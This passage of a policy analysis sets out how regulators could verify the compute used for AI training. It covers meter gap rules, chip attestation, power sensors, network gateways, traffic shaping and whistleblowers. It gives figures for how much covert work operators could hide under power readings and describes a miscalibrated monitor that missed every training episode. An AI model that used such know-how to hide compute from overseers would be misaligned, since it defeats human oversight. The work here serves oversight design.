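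For sulphur dioxide, a plant whose meter has worked at least 95 per cent of the time can fill a gap of up to a day with the average of the hours before and after. For a longer gap, it must enter at least the 90th percentile of its last 720 valid hours. If the meter has worked only 80 to 90 per cent of the time, the plant enters the highest value from those 720 hours. Below 80 per cent, it enters the highest concentration it could emit. Plants need an allowance for every ton they report, so neglecting a meter costs them money.

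A compute version could work the same way. A provider with good records would fill a short gap in its counter readings with the average of the readings on either side, while one with poor records would have to assume every chip ran at its peak. If three days of readings were missing for a customer running 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, a provider with poor records would have to enter 2.6 × 10^24 operations, although the customer had performed only 1.0 × 10^24. The regulator could treat the 2 million unexplained hours as belonging to one unnamed customer running at peak. That customer would add 7.1 × 10^24 operations a month and pass 10^25 in the second month, which would trigger an inspection.

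The rule needs one change for compute. A power plant pays for its own overstated emissions, but a provider loses nothing when the return overstates a customer's operations. A developer could also cross a legal threshold because of a provider's broken counter. Substitute values should therefore lead to inspections and deductions from the provider's metering fee, but should not count towards the developer's legal total.

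### Six layers of evidence

Audits of this kind still rely heavily on the provider's own records. Baker and colleagues looked for evidence that would remain reliable even if a government helped its companies cheat. They reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and identified six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | Readiness in 2025 | Main open problem | Protection of secrets |
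|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Versions on sale, but probably open to attack | Making chips secure against their own operators and suppliers | Tests run in protected memory, and only the result leaves |
| Network taps | Need new engineering, most of all between individual chips | Establishing from the traffic that only the declared job ran | Both sides vet the devices and limit what they send out |
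| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Basic meters exist, but the analysis is unsolved | Predicting a job's best utilisation and power draw | Secured chips analyse the readings, or inspectors read them on site |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon | Loyal staff, or too few who know | Agreed limits on what staff may disclose |
| Staff interviews | Could start soon | Staff who lie convincingly | A narrow list of agreed questions |
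| National intelligence | Already exists | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | None built in |

They also split the task into four claims that a verifier has to establish: that the declared work took place, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever claim the verifier checks least well, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance for that claim. For example, counting chips accurately in declared data centres would not help a regulator that never looks for undeclared ones.

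A national regulator has an easier task than a treaty inspector. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier who trusts the chips' own counters does not need outside sensors to measure compute. An American regulator may well trust counters that Nvidia designed, provided that the cloud company cannot alter the readings before the regulator receives them. The regulator can also demand documents and enter buildings under domestic law. For American chips in a Malaysian data centre, its position would be closer to that of a treaty inspector.

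### Electricity, sales and location

Electricity records come from a utility that usually has no stake in AI. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compare using these records to the way economists have checked China's reported growth against its energy use. They think investigators could reasonably estimate a site's operations from its energy use, although perhaps only well enough to catch large violations.

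The electricity bill for a whole building would probably not reveal the false idle hours in the example. If an idle chip draws 100 watts and a busy one 700, running chips at full power for the 4 million hours reported as idle would add 2.4 gigawatt-hours to the roughly 47 that the chips already use. That 5 per cent increase could easily be mistaken for extra cooling in a hot month. A meter on each rack would show the supposedly idle chips drawing seven times their idle power.

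Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much extra work a dishonest operator could fit under an ordinary-looking power reading. Leaving aside uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, the hidden work as a share of the machine's capacity is at most

h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one declared operation could plausibly take, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could take. For example, if the declared work uses half the capacity, r_high is 1.2, and r_low and r_hidden are both 0.8, then the limit is a quarter of capacity.

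Using measurements on Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Real schedules may never reach this worst case, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. If the verifier could rerun the declared work to measure its true energy use, and impose other restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9 per cent.

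Even that is a lot of compute at a large site. The 100,000 H100s in the example have a peak capacity of 2.6 × 10^26 operations a month. If the A100 result carried over to them, 5.9 per cent of that capacity would be 1.5 × 10^25, enough to pass the EU threshold in a month. The estimate by Wasil and colleagues is therefore too optimistic if the operator is trying to deceive. If the provider declares no work, h is zero and only the uncertainty about overheads remains, so meters are most useful for checking chips that the provider says are idle.

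An auditor can get an independent figure for installed capacity from chip sales. Wasil and colleagues suggest searching customs data for chip imports that far exceed what a region's declared sites need. They cite the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. Baker and colleagues propose tracking a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. Companies have less reason to resist sharing sales records, which show how much capacity they own but nothing about their models or customers.

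Wasil and colleagues also list automatic tracking of chips' locations, which would need rules on how manufacturers design hardware. In one version, a server at a known place sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds is at most about 400 kilometres away. This can show that a chip has left Malaysia, for example, but not who is renting it.

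### Signed records from chips

A chip can sign a message only if it holds a private key that its operator cannot read. It also needs secure boot, a feature that lets it start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues describe how a chip with both could produce an attestation, a signed statement about its own activity:

1. The customer loads a job and declares what it is, and which parts of memory will hold the model and the data.
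2. The approved software compares the declaration with what the job does.
3. The chip signs a certificate that records the result and the computing time.
4. The verifier checks the signature and adds the time to the chip's total.

The obvious way to cheat is to delete an inconvenient certificate. To prevent this, the chip can keep a count that only goes up and sign the current figure on request. The verifier sends a new random number with each request so that the operator cannot reuse an old answer. The verifier can also apply the reconciliation equation. If the certificates cover 66 million hours but the chips ran for 68 million, some certificates are missing.

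Confidential computing can keep customers' code and data private. This hardware feature processes encrypted information without showing it to the operator, and the verifier might learn only that a job passed. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and others have introduced or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

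Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined operator. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken comparable features, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. A hardware flaw usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A usage report needs much less than this. The regulator wants to know which chips ran, for how long and roughly how hard, so a signed counter would be enough. The counter would not have to inspect the model or the data, which avoids the unsolved problem of recognising a disguised model in memory. The chip would still need a key and software that its operator cannot tamper with.

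### Sensors and network devices

Sensors outside the chip avoid many of these weaknesses, because the regulator can add them to existing machines and choose who makes them. Further tests in the same paper show that the weak point of Kimpson's current monitor is the recordings of permitted work it relies on.

When the recordings covered text generation but not idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle period, which made it useless, though the fault was obvious. When Kimpson left idle time out of the data used to teach the monitor what was normal, but included it in the data used to set the alarm level, the monitor missed all 188 training episodes and raised no false alarms. An inspector who saw only its output would have seen no sign of a problem.

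Inspectors can catch this fault by running a known training job. The properly prepared monitor flagged all such work, and the faulty one flagged 0.17 per cent. This test would miss the case described earlier, in which the recordings contained some training, because that monitor still flagged openly run training. Inspectors should therefore also supervise the original recordings. All these results come from one H200 running small models.

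A reading of electrical current contains no code or text, but physical signals can still reveal sensitive information. Kimpson and colleagues cite work that recovered a model's design from a GPU's magnetic emissions. It is safer to analyse the readings inside the data centre and send out only the alarms. Baker and colleagues point to the IAEA's practice of having inspectors read device logs on site under the owner's supervision.

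Network taps collect richer information, but far too much to store in full. Traffic to a single server could fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, and traffic to a single chip could fill it in about one second, so the devices would have to store random samples. Tapping the links between individual chips would also require redesigning proprietary hardware. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from these random samples that a cluster ran only the declared job.

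Cankaya and colleagues avoid the fast internal links by placing a gateway where the data centre connects to the outside world. The gateway computes a hash of everything that passes through it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The provider keeps the data, and the verifier receives only the hashes. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The provider must submit the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the work and reports whether it complied.

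Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters in the optical cables let the provider see everything that goes to the verifier and confirm that it consists only of hashes. The gateway is meant to stop anyone from getting the results of a hidden computation out unnoticed, though it doesn't prevent the computation itself. It works only if inspectors also ensure that the building has no other connection. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

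The verifier and the provider both need to trust the facility where the data is checked. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", in which the verifier supplies and secures the computers while the provider controls what leaves the room. The verifier could use it to rerun randomly chosen stretches of a training job, each between two saved checkpoints. Rerunning 2 per cent of Llama 3.1's 30.84 million GPU-hours would cost about $1.2 million at $2 an hour. If the job had 1,000 stretches, the verifier would rerun 20 of them. If a tenth of all the stretches were false, this would find at least one false stretch 88 per cent of the time. A developer might still be able to invent checkpoints that pass, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which extra tests would rule this out.

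Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes limiting what a data centre can do instead of recording what it does. The company is developing a system that would divide a data centre into groups of 72 chips and give each group a 1 gigabit per second connection. It estimates that this is at least twice what a group needs to answer users' questions. A router would send each request to a random group, so that groups could not easily work together on training. Nobody would have to read customers' data or obtain a copy of their models.

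Lucid Computing estimates, using an AI research tool, that secretly training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long. With a limit of 10 gigabits per second, the figure would fall to about 35 times. The company acknowledges that nobody has built or attacked the system, and that the design gives weaker guarantees for models smaller than today's largest. The groups could no longer be used for ordinary training or fine-tuning, so the design suits a site that declares it only serves finished models, not a general cloud.

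It may also allow reinforcement learning, because most of the chips in such a run generate text. But sending an updated 6-terabyte model to a group at 1 gigabit per second would take more than 13 hours and slow the process down badly. Sending a model a hundredth of that size would take eight minutes.

### People who know

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, not including most of the staff who build and run data centres. If a verifier shows an employee the part of a report that covers her own work, she may notice that it is false even if she knows of no plot to deceive. For example, an engineer who looked after 20,000 chips in March will know that a reported figure of 12,000 is wrong.

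A hotline may not be enough if the employer monitors its staff's computers. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a longer visit would not give a whistleblower away. A domestic regulator could achieve the same purpose with confidential interviews during an ordinary audit.

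Whistleblowers can receive large rewards when the penalties are large. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three whistleblowers revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. A regulator can discourage invented accusations by paying only after it has confirmed the facts independently, for instance from hashes or meter readings.

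Trade secrets also need protection when employees talk to a verifier. Baker and colleagues suggest that the company and the verifier agree in advance on what employees may discuss, and rule out sharing copies of models, data and code. An employee could check the company's declaration on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both the company and the verifier, and say only whether it matches what she knows.

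This evidence could become scarcer as AI systems take over more engineering work, because fewer people will know what a cluster is doing. Baker and colleagues expect that some people still will, including managers and the staff who maintain the buildings. For example, a technician who replaces failed chips can tell whether a rack has been idle all month, even if she doesn't know which model the cluster is running.
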